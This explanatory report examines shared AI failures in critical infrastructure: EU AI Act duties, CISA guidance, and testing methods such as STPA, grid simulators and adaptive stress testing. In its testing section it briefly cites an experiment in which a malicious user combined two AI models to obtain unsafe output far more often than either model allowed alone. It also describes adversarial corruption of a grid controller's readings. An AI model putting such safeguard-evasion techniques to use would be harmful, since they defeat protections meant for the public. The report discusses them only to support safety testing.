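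Senator Mark Warner said AI tools find security flaws so quickly that organisations must patch many systems at once, which strains systems not built for such rapid change. The best example is a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites by one security firm's estimate. Another firm, Calif, found them in August 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October, a day after details leaked, and governments in several countries took websites offline as a precaution.

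Warner's explanation has official support in one of the six cases. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to PHP patches, after which some systems did not restart as expected. That is consistent with the NSA's description, since patching is a form of maintenance. But hurried patching is a poor explanation for Microsoft's case, because the company spread its July change over several weeks and the change then ran without trouble for more than three months. The FAA's contractor was replacing old network equipment. JPMorgan, Apple and Marriott have said too little for outsiders to judge.

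WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports Warner's later, broader statement that the disruptions were probably unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer. This fits Microsoft's case better, because a fix introduced the defect and a resilience measure added the load. It is also a weaker claim, since routine changes caused outages long before AI could find security flaws.

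A shared trigger, such as a faulty update, can stop ten companies in the same hour. Hurried patching, or the staff cuts that some people blamed, would instead be a shared pressure, which makes failures more frequent for weeks or months without making them fall on the same day. Companies could test for such a pressure by comparing how often their software changes failed before and after 21 October. By late November, the government and the affected companies still said they had no evidence that the outages were linked, and no published investigation had identified a common trigger.

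### The case for sharing

Shared software and suppliers can spread repairs as well as faults. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Cloudflare activated protection against the PHP flaws for its customers, including those who pay nothing, about nine hours before the flaws were publicly disclosed. If each website had run its own software, no single patch could have fixed them all, and many owners would never have found their flaws.

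Sharing also lets operators pool their testing. Ten companies that can each run 1,000 hours of tests could together run 10,000 hours on one model. But sharing a component doesn't guarantee that anyone will maintain it properly. The PHP flaws had been known since at least 2024, and the foundation that supports the language blamed the delay on its security team's decision process and a lack of resources, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026).

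Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers can now exploit a flaw in hours or days, rather than months. Companies that used to test every patch thoroughly may no longer have time. If 1,000 companies install a patch on the same day, and each installation has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking something, about ten companies will have trouble that day. If they spread the installations over 50 days, the expected total is the same, but the later companies can learn from the early failures, though they remain exposed to attackers for longer.

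The quality of models can matter more than their diversity. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, groups of five programs from a single model gained least from voting but were the most reliable, at 0.94 compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. This may be because the strongest models supplied more of the usable programs. Hossain and colleagues found that their three leading models scored higher than a more diverse panel on one test set (93.3 against 91.5 per cent) but lower on another (68.0 against 71.3 per cent).

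Whether sharing is worthwhile also depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. Suppose ten operators replace their separate systems, which fail independently on 1 per cent of days, with a better-tested shared system that fails on 0.2 per cent of days, stopping all ten each time. The average number of failures falls by four fifths. If each failure does the same harm, sharing is better. But if harm grows with the square of the number of operators that are down, because customers have nowhere else to go, the average harm nearly doubles. The shared system would then have to fail on fewer than about 0.11 per cent of days to be better. Hospitals that send patients to one another in an emergency are closer to this second case than shops that each sell something different.

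## What do laws, regulators and standards require?

An operator that fails together with its neighbours bears only part of the harm, so it may spend less on preventing shared failures than the public would want. Laws can correct this by setting requirements for operators and their suppliers. The European Union's AI Act does so for some infrastructure, but its main requirements do not apply until December 2027 and mostly concern one AI system at a time. Security agencies and standards bodies have published voluntary advice that operators can use now.

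### Which infrastructure AI does the AI Act cover?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It applies to providers, which develop and supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Both must already take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, whatever their systems do, but they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

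Much heavier duties will apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I. The infrastructure entry in Annex III, as reproduced by the EU legal texts website Springlex (2024), covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

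A 2022 EU directive on resilience defines critical infrastructure more broadly. Sharma and Pursiainen list its 11 sectors, which include banking, finance, health, food and transport of every kind. Other laws regulate those sectors, but the Annex III entry does not make their AI high-risk. A bank and an electricity company could therefore have different duties under the Act even if both used the same model in the same data centre.

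In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software that only optimises performance, improves efficiency or automates work does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider decides what its system is for, but it cannot avoid the high-risk class by stating a harmless purpose for a dangerous system.

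The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples to accompany its draft guidelines on this question.

| What the AI does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing the signals | No |
| Translates between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes |
| Measures pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes |
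| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasts imbalances between electricity supply and demand | No |

The Commission concedes that a wrong forecast of imbalances could mislead the grid operator and the market and affect the grid's stability, but it excludes the forecast because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm. That may be reasonable for a single forecast, which an operator can check and back up with reserves, but it is harder to defend when many operators buy the same one. Suppose ten grid operators' forecasts are typically wrong by 100 megawatts (MW) each. If the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by about 316 MW, but if all ten forecasts make the same error, the total is typically wrong by 1,000 MW. The classification would be the same in both cases, because it depends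 on what each system does and not on how many operators use it.

The outage warning is out of scope for a different reason. The Commission describes it as one of several precautions, giving staff more information but taking no action itself, so a false warning does not cause an outage. But a missed warning can do harm if staff have stopped looking for trouble themselves. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency wrote with Australia's cyber agency and seven others, warns of this kind of overreliance. The Commission's reasoning also assumes that the other precautions would still work when the AI fails, which is less certain if they use the same data.

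Some of the examples are hard to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies in power grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check. The same software could fit both descriptions, so its classification may depend on how the provider describes it in the manual.

McCann FitzGerald, a law firm, calls the infrastructure category a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once to qualify. The guidelines were still a draft when another law firm, Paul, Weiss, described them in July 2026, so the Commission could still reclassify some of these examples.

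### When do the duties begin?

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and set deadlines for some of the work that should precede them.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Each country must have a working AI sandbox, a supervised setting for developing and testing AI |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring AI after its sale is due |
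| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for infrastructure and the other uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and unprepared national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, an officially recognised technical specification, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, each provider must work out how much testing is enough. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and a product safety law.

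After December 2027, the duties will cover systems already in service only if their designs change significantly. A private electricity company that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore run it indefinitely without complying. The exemption could last for decades, because infrastructure equipment may stay in service that long, as the FAA's old routers did. It also gives companies a reason to avoid redesigning an old system, even when a redesign would make it safer. A city that runs its own traffic lights would have to comply by August 2030, because public authorities have a later deadline that applies whether or not the design has changed.

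Aviation follows its own safety law. The Omnibus amends that law so that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components, but it sets no date for writing them. For industrial machinery, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

National authorities will supervise most infrastructure AI. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems in which one company developed both the general-purpose model and the product built on it, but it exempts critical infrastructure. This leaves supervision with authorities that are more likely to know the local grid or water company. But if operators in ten countries use the same model, up to ten authorities may each see only part of a shared weakness. The law requires authorities to cooperate,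 and their ability to spot such a weakness will depend heavily on how much they tell one another.

### What must a high-risk system withstand?

Article 15 of the Act covers robustness. The copy on the European Commission's official help site (*Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, is optional.

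The requirement therefore covers interaction with other systems, but mainly as something the AI must withstand. The wording is much less clear about harm the AI causes to other systems by protecting itself. The data centres in Virginia were very resilient in this sense, because their equipment switched to backup power during voltage dips, even though the sudden loss of load then had to be managed on the grid. That equipment was not AI, but an AI controller that learned to do the same would seem to satisfy the article's wording. An AI system that stayed connected through the dips might meet the requirement less well, even if it was better for the grid.

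"As resilient as possible" also sets no numerical threshold. One provider might test its system against the loss of a single sensor, and another against the loss of its whole communications network for eight hours. Both could claim to have done what was possible at a reasonable cost. Harmonised standards could supply thresholds, which is another reason their delay matters.

Article 15 has a separate clause on feedback loops, which requires providers to reduce as far as possible the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. The clause covers only systems that continue to learn after they enter service. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses the term "feedback loop" more broadly, for any cycle in which a model's outputs alter the data it then receives. The route-guidance app described earlier followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so the clause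 would not apply to it. Article 15's general requirement on interaction might still apply if the app were high-risk.

The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that it allows fully automatic operation, but people must be able to oversee the system and must have the competence, training and authority to do so. Where relevant, the system must have built-in limits that it cannot override. The Act sets no maximum time for a person to intervene, so an overseer could meet these conditions and still be too slow to help in a collapse as fast as the Iberian blackout.

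Operators seldom build their own models, and the Omnibus strengthens their claim to information from suppliers. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give the system's provider. If somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. These rules pass information down a single supply chain. They do not require anyone to tell an electricity company that the telephone company it depends on has bought the same model.

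### What must providers report?

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI must report serious incidents to the authorities. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines these to include incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. According to AI CERTs, providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

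The word "indirectly" suits interdependent infrastructure because the worst effects may appear several steps from the AI. But "irreversible" might exclude disruptions like the Iberian blackout and the US ground stop, which both ended within a day. If AI caused a similar failure, the provider would have to report any resulting deaths or serious damage, but might not have to report the disruption itself. The European Commission published draft guidance on these definitions in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. A broad reading of "irreversible" in the final version could bring more blackouts under the reporting requirement.

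In practice, Article 73 probably binds no provider of infrastructure AI before 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone the article, but the duty applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply to infrastructure until that date.

Many of the failures in earlier sections would also fall outside the reporting duty because the AI involved was not a safety component. The Commission's examples exclude software that monitors a power grid's network solely for cybersecurity. By the same reasoning, Cloudflare's bot detector would probably not be high-risk, although a file made for it helped to take down a large part of the web. The duty also excludes near misses, which high reliability organisations treat as warnings. If an AI system recommends opening the wrong breaker and an operator refuses, the provider has nothing to report because no harm followed, even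 if 20 other control rooms use the same system.

### Advice for operational technology

CISA's principles cover AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and signals. Nine agencies from seven countries issued them on 3 December 2025. They focus on machine learning, language models and AI agents. Operators are not required to follow them, because the document describes every action in it as voluntary.

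CISA advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should test it away from live equipment, then in more realistic trials, and only then in production. They should limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They should also set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures.

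The agencies state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Predictive models are already common close to the equipment, where they detect faults or forecast maintenance, while language models mostly work on the business side with exported data. CISA prefers that the plant send data to the AI without giving the AI standing access to plant systems. This loosens the coupling because an AI error must pass through a person or another system before it can move a valve.

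Operators should also know how the number of false alarms a system raises compares with the number of real faults. Suppose that ten of 1,000 generators are about to fail, and that an AI system detects nine of them but also raises an alarm for 5 per cent of the healthy ones. It will raise about 50 false alarms and nine correct ones. The supplier could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 90 per cent, even though about 85 per cent of the alarms would be false.

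Several recommendations concern contracts. Operators should ask vendors which products contain AI, where the models run, and whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. They should have the right to switch AI features off, and vendors who discover that the AI can give improper advice should tell them. With these answers, an operator could work out some of its shared dependencies. But a small water company may struggle to get them from a large supplier, because it has little bargaining power and the guidance gives it no legal right to insist.

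CISA lists cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions" among the risks of AI. The measures it recommends against this include testing, monitoring, human oversight and fallbacks. Operators would apply all the measures within their own organisations or with their vendors, and none involves testing with another operator's systems.

The document's worked example has the same limit. A fictional company considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. The only risk in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. Suppose ten power stations bought this system, and during a heatwave it wrongly flagged the same part in all of them. Each station could sensibly stop its generator for an inspection, and the grid would lose ten generators while demand was high. Assessing the system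 separately at each station, however carefully, would not reveal this problem.

### What technical standards add

International standards are usually voluntary but more precise than laws. Sharma and Pursiainen describe two that are relevant to infrastructure. One of them, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, covers AI in safety-related functions and includes the option to surround AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that use no AI. For example, a learned controller might choose a pump's speed, while a simple pressure switch stops the pump if the pressure exceeds a fixed limit. Engineers can then analyse the switch without understanding the controller.

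ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 is about whether people can control an AI system. It covers how well they can observe the system's state, how control passes between the AI and a person, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how engineers verify all this. Waymo's backlog of requests in San Francisco shows why engineers need to test the transfer of control with many machines at once.

Neither standard was written only for power stations or water plants, and CISA reports that current international AI standards are broadly designed for office and business computing. It recommends three documents on securing AI models, systems and data from ETSI, a European standards institute. These help defend against attackers but are not designed to prevent ordinary forecasting errors or harmful interactions between controllers that each work correctly. CISA also cautions that AI systems may not meet the strict safety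 standards that infrastructure must already meet.

Thapa and colleagues similarly found that existing AI and cybersecurity frameworks offer useful principles but limited guidance for the conditions in which operators work. They propose judging AI in infrastructure by five criteria: how quickly staff can contain a failure after detecting it, how well people can understand the AI's output, how well it withstands attacks, how the operator manages supply-chain risks, and how well it responds to incidents. The time to containment could be particularly useful to regulators because an inspector can measure it in an exercise, whereas nobody can measure whether a system is "as resilient as possible".

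### Who must test several operators' systems together?

The table compares the instruments by whom they bind and how far they deal with interaction.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What they must show or do | In force? | Interaction with other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III and Article 15 | Providers and deployers of high-risk infrastructure AI | Resilience to faults, human oversight | From 2 December 2027 | Mainly as a source of faults to withstand |
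| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | Report serious incidents | In practice from 2 December 2027 | Only after harm |
| AI Act, sandboxes | EU countries | Offer supervised testing | By 2 August 2027 | Joint tests possible |
| CISA's principles | Nobody | Staged tests, a fallback without AI | Voluntary | Within one operator's plant |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 8200 | Nobody by themselves | Safety functions around AI, transfer of control | Voluntary | Between the AI, its operators and equipment |

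None of these instruments requires anyone to test several operators' AI systems together. Providers are responsible for their own systems and operators for their own plants, but neither is responsible for behaviour that emerges between plants. Responsibility can also be split between regulators, as in California, where one regulator handled Waymo's passenger safety and another handled its road safety.

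The case for requiring joint tests is that operators bear only part of the cost of a shared failure. Suppose an outage affecting ten operators would cost each of them €2 million and the public €80 million, and a yearly joint test costing €500,000 would cut the annual chance of such an outage by one percentage point. The test would save the operators a combined €200,000 a year on average, so they would not pay for it voluntarily. It would save society as a whole €1 million a year, twice what it costs. Thapa and colleagues write that operators are adopting AI faster than assurance methods are maturing, which suggests that waiting will leave more untested connections in place.

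The case for requiring joint tests lacks evidence. If the test in the same example cut the chance of an outage by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save society €100,000, less than half of what the test costs. Nobody has published evidence on whether this reduction or the larger one assumed earlier is more realistic, and investigators have traced none of the large blackouts and outages in earlier sections to AI systems that misled one another. The EU has already had to postpone duties that turned out to be more burdensome than expected. A rule on joint testing would be harder to meet than those duties because engineers have no agreed standard for such a test.

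Joint tests could also create a security risk. They would need details of several operators' equipment and procedures, and CISA warns that network diagrams, asset inventories and safety documents are highly valuable to attackers. It gives a similar warning about collecting operational data in one place. If a regulator built a detailed model of a country's power, water and telephone networks, the model would be very useful for finding weaknesses, which would also make it a valuable target for attackers.

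A rule could instead limit the effects any large user or supplier may have on its neighbours, whether or not it uses AI. The requirements NERC and PJM have proposed for large computing loads are a step in this direction. Such rules avoid arguments about what counts as AI and can apply to both cryptocurrency mines and data centres. They work best for dangers engineers can already identify and measure, such as a sudden loss of load, and offer less protection against interactions nobody has yet seen.

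EU authorities could start looking for such interactions without a new law. The Omnibus lets countries set up joint sandboxes, including ones that span sectors, and sandboxes may include supervised tests in real conditions. An electricity company, a telephone company and their shared AI supplier could use one to find out how their systems behave together. Participation would be voluntary, so the results might come mostly from companies that already take the problem seriously.

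## How can AI be tested for failures that appear only in the whole system?

Suppose a regional grid company wants to use a neural network to control voltage. Every few seconds, the controller reads the voltage at 30 substations and sets how much reactive power 20 wind and solar plants supply or absorb. Its commands travel over a telephone company's lines, and the telephone exchanges run on electricity from the same grid. Each plant also has protection that disconnects it if voltage gets too high.

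The company can test the controller alone by feeding it recorded voltages and checking its commands. That would reveal many faults but leave out the kind of reaction that spread the Iberian blackout. In this test, the recorded voltages do not change when the controller issues a command, no plant disconnects, and no exchange loses power.

### How many tests are enough?

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the company needs about 47,000 in total. If engineers retrain the controller to remove the fault, they must start counting again, because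 the earlier trials tested a different controller.

A simulator makes it practical to run 30,000 trials. If each trial takes five minutes, 100 computers would finish them all in about a day. Waiting for 30,000 serious disturbances on the real grid would take nearly 580 years at a rate of one a week. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble conditions in service, and testers would learn little about a winter storm from 30,000 variations on a mild spring afternoon.

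The number of possible combinations also makes testing difficult. If the grid has 30 components, each of which can be working, degraded or failed, there are 3,915 pairs of states, 109,620 triples and about 2 × 10¹⁴ full combinations. Testing every full combination at 1,000 tests a second would take more than 6,000 years.

Covering the pairs is much easier. Each test sets the state of all 30 components, so it covers 435 pairs at once, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 3,915 possible pairs of states. This method, called combinatorial testing, works well if failures need only two or three conditions at once. The Three Mile Island accident needed four conditions, and there are about 2.2 million ways to choose four of the 30 components and a state for each. Combinations of states also leave out timing, and the AWS outage happened only because two programs acted in an unlucky order.

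### Does component evidence survive integration?

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) draw on a review of 240 documented testing practices to make a more basic objection to component tests. Engineers normally assume that a part will behave after installation much as it did in its own tests, and that they can predict the whole system's behaviour from its parts and their specified connections. They argue that groups of AI agents undermine both assumptions, because each agent receives input that another agent produces while the system runs, which no tester supplied and no specification limits.

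In one of the paper's scenarios, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for the same operation. Each plan may be sound, but the three may assume different troop positions and timetables. The contradiction appears only when another agent combines the plans, so no test of a single agent could find it.

Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a malicious user obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that a system can be unsafe even when its components seem safe separately, but because the misuse was deliberate, it does not show how often accidents would happen.

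Testing the whole group can still give misleading results. According to the same review, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs, so a tester who ran each design once could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

The argument is weaker for the voltage controller, because the paper excludes classical machine learning and because the controller receives 30 numbers and sends 20 in a fixed format, so engineers can specify its connections in advance. But its commands still change the voltages it reads next, so passing component tests does not establish that it will work in the grid, though these tests can rule out a bad controller with little effort. Even for agents, the paper concludes that testers can support narrow claims, such as safe performance in a stated role and range of conditions. It recommends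 reassessing the whole group whenever an agent joins or the group's structure changes.

### Looking for dangerous interactions on paper

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) puts Leveson's control theory of accidents to practical use. It can begin before anyone has built the system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
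2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process. The controllers may be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents.
3. They examine how each control action could become unsafe.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

For the third stage, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists the ways an action could cause a hazard: it could be missing, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or stopped too soon. The table applies this list to a command for plants to absorb reactive power, which lowers voltage.

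| Problem with the command | Possible hazard |
|---|---|
| Missing | Voltage rises until plants disconnect |
| Incorrect | Plants supply reactive power when voltage is already high |
| Mistimed | Plants lower the voltage after it has already fallen |
| Out of sequence | Older voltage equipment switches off before the plants take over |
| Too long | Voltage drops too far when demand rises in the evening |
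| Stopped too soon | Voltage jumps as 20 plants stop absorbing at once |

In the mistimed case, the voltage readings may have been correct when the substations sent them, the command may have been right for those readings, and the plants may have carried it out correctly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same general point, that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly. In this case, the analysts might require plants to ignore any command based on readings more than two seconds old.

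*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, describes STPA as a worst-case analysis. STPA identifies what could happen but not how often, and it can miss interactions that no analyst imagines. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* notes that researchers found STPA potentially useful but too slow for rapid software development, and that developers often lack the expertise to use it. The delay matters less to a grid company that expects to use a controller for 20 years.

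### Simulating the controller and the grid

A simulator can let the controller's commands change the voltages that the controller reads next. For the regional grid, the simulator should also include the plants' protection systems and the telephone exchanges with their batteries. Otherwise, a simulated power cut would never interrupt the controller's communications. Few published tests connect several infrastructures this way, and the best-documented tests of learned controllers simulate only the power grid.

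Many of them use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. It was the basis for the annual Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions from 2019 to 2023. A program must keep a simulated grid running for days or weeks, in five-minute steps. When a line is close to overload, the program can reroute power by changing connections inside substations, which costs almost nothing, or change generator output, which is expensive.

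*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turns Grid2Op into a standard set of 39 tasks, developed with help from grid operators. A line that stays overloaded for more than two steps disconnects, and its power shifts to other lines. The run ends if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated. Some tasks include planned maintenance, and some add an "opponent" that disconnects lines without warning. In a related test environment with 118 substations, the opponent can disconnect one line in each of three areas at once.

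*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several programs on a grid with 14 substations and no opponent, for up to 28 simulated days.

| Program | Average share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| Basic learned program (DQN) | 1.1% |
| No action | 10.5% |
| Another standard learned program (PPO) | 40.3% |
| Improved PPO with fixed rules | 91.8% |
| Learning combined with tree search | 98.4% |

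One learned program performed worse than using no program. The best one used tree search, which tries sequences of actions in a simulator before choosing one. A version that searched without guidance from learned estimates still kept the grid running for about 90 per cent of the period. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the intelligence in grid control may come more from search and knowledge of physics than from reinforcement learning. Programs without reinforcement learning also took several top-three places in the competitions.

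The paper describes the 14-substation benchmark as effectively solved, with an average score of 98.4 per cent. But if the failed runs end halfway through on average, about 3 per cent of the 28-day periods end in a grid collapse. That would be one collapse every two or three years, on a very small grid with no unexpected line failures.

### Do learned controllers beat simple rules?

Marchesini and colleagues greatly improved learned controllers with a simple rule that made them do nothing while every line was below 95 per cent of its capacity. On the 14-substation grid, this raised DQN's survival from 7 to 86 per cent and PPO's from 74 to 99 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Zetto and colleagues, partly because Marchesini's programs had fewer actions to choose from. On the larger grids, with 36 or 118 substations, no program that rerouted power exceeded 29 per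 cent survival, or about eight days out of 28, even with added rules. These were standard algorithms trained for at most 48 hours, so specialised programs can do better.

*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) made a more direct comparison between a new learned method and a "greedy" program that learns nothing. The greedy program tries the available actions one step ahead in the simulator and takes the best. Both kept a 14-substation grid running for the full week. On a 36-substation grid, the greedy program scored about 6 per cent higher but took 184 milliseconds a step, against 0.9 for the learned method. That difference hardly matters when decisions are five minutes apart, although trying every action would take much longer on a real grid with thousands of substations.

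On the 118-substation grid, with its opponent, all the methods fell far short of the possible 168 hours on average. PPO lasted about nine hours, the new method 36, and an engineered program adapted from a 2023 competition winner 60. The engineered program combines earlier successful approaches with safety rules, and the new method could take only one action at a time. Dogoulis and Cordy used five test weeks for each grid, too few to estimate the differences between the methods precisely. Learned programs can outperform doing nothing, but these results do not show that learning alone outperforms well-designed rules.

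They are also only indirect evidence about the voltage controller, because the programs mostly rerouted power around overloaded lines. The regional company would have to run its own comparison, testing the learned controller and its current fixed-rule controller under the same disturbances.

### Searching for failures

Testing only with random disturbances can make a controller look safer than it is. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos altered the measurements that a trained controller received from a simulated 14-substation power grid, but left the grid itself intact. Missing and incorrect readings at random times usually reduced the controller's survival time by less than 10 per cent. When the researchers trained a second program to choose which readings to alter and when, survival time fell to less than 30 per cent of normal.

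The second program changed about 53 of the controller's decisions per 1,000 steps, only about 1.6 times the 34 changed by the most frequent random faults, so the timing of its faults probably mattered a great deal. But the program could also replace readings with very large numbers, so more extreme faults may have caused some of the extra damage.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures that are reasonably likely to occur. A simulator normally draws random events, such as a pilot's turns, from a statistical model, but here a search algorithm chooses them. It scores each run by whether a failure occurred, how close the system came to one, and how probable the events were, then concentrates on the most promising choices. The method returns the most likely path to failure that the algorithm found.

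*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The search found near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters among three. The algorithm was designed to find near collisions and the aircraft started on courses likely to conflict, so these figures are not failure rates. In a separate simulation of nearly six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1 in 5,700.

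Some of the three-aircraft failures were emergent. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two, in which case it stays level and they fly around it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, all follow the same vertical rate, and none gets out of the way. No test with two aircraft could reveal this failure. The developers already knew of the problem, which is some evidence that the search finds real weaknesses and not just oddities of the simulator.

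The method can also compare two versions of a system by looking for cases where only one fails. In equal searches of 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only the older system, TCAS, failed. ACAS X was safer overall, but it sometimes warned pilots too late because its designers wanted fewer unnecessary alerts. The grid company could run the same comparison after each update to its controller, since an update that lowers the total number of failures may still introduce new ones.

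If a search finds no failure, either none exists or the algorithm missed it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that stress testing provides no guarantee, because it may not cover every scenario. The algorithm is also limited to varying what the simulator allows. In the ACAS X study, sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find a failure caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignored the warning.

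### Tests with real equipment and on the live grid

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect real equipment to a simulator that runs in real time. The company could connect the controller's actual computer and one plant's control unit, and simulate the other 19 plants. This can reveal delays, wrong settings and incompatible messages that a software model of the equipment leaves out, but it can miss problems that occur only with many real devices. The test equipment also has to match what is in service. Microsoft missed the defect behind its email outage partly because its test hardware was weaker.

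Fault injection on the live system means deliberately disabling part of it while staff watch. On a mild night with spare generation, the company could cut the controller's link to one plant. This would also test the alarms, the staff and the telephone company's response, none of which a simulator represents well. For groups of agents, Richard and colleagues suggest inserting known errors where one agent hands work to another, and using an STPA diagram to choose which handoffs to test.

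The company can responsibly inject only faults that it expects the grid to survive, so the largest disturbances remain untested. Even a routine test can harm users, as Twitter's peak-load test did while exposing a real weakness.

In shadow operation, the controller receives live data and the company records its commands without carrying them out. This can expose faulty sensors, strange commands and conditions missing from the training data, with almost no risk to the grid. But the commands never affect the voltage, so shadow operation, like a test on recorded data, cannot show how the grid would respond to them. Evidence about rare events also accumulates slowly. If four serious disturbances occur in a year and the controller's commands look right in all four, its true failure rate in such disturbances could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

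Shadow operation remains useful after the controller goes into service. Richard and colleagues describe keeping an unchanged copy of the approved AI system and giving it a sample of the live inputs. If the copy and the working system begin to respond differently, the original test results may no longer apply.

A staged release finally lets the controller act, first on one plant, then on five, and eventually on all 20. Each stage limits the harm from a mistake, but some feedback becomes dangerous only at full scale. Suppose each plant adds 0.06 to the loop gain. With five plants, a disturbance shrinks to 30 per cent of its size on each trip around the loop. With ten, it shrinks to 60 per cent. With 20, the gain is 1.2, so the disturbance grows by 20 per cent on each trip.

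Both early stages would pass if the company checked only whether voltage stayed within limits. By measuring how quickly disturbances faded, it could see the gain double between five and ten plants and stop adding plants before reaching 17. Real effects may not add up so simply, but slower recovery at each stage is a useful warning.

Staging can also miss a defect that appears only in rare conditions, as it did with Microsoft's faulty change. A stage should therefore last until the system has run under a range of difficult conditions, rather than for a fixed number of weeks.

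### What if the simulator leaves out the interaction that matters?

Critics can point out that a simulator contains only the interactions its builders included, while the most dangerous failures often involve interactions nobody expected. Evidence from the grid supports this criticism, since existing models could not predict how most of the data-centre load that NERC examined would behave in a disturbance. A controller could pass 30,000 trials with such a model and still fail when several data centres disconnected together, and more trials would not help because they would all share the model's error.

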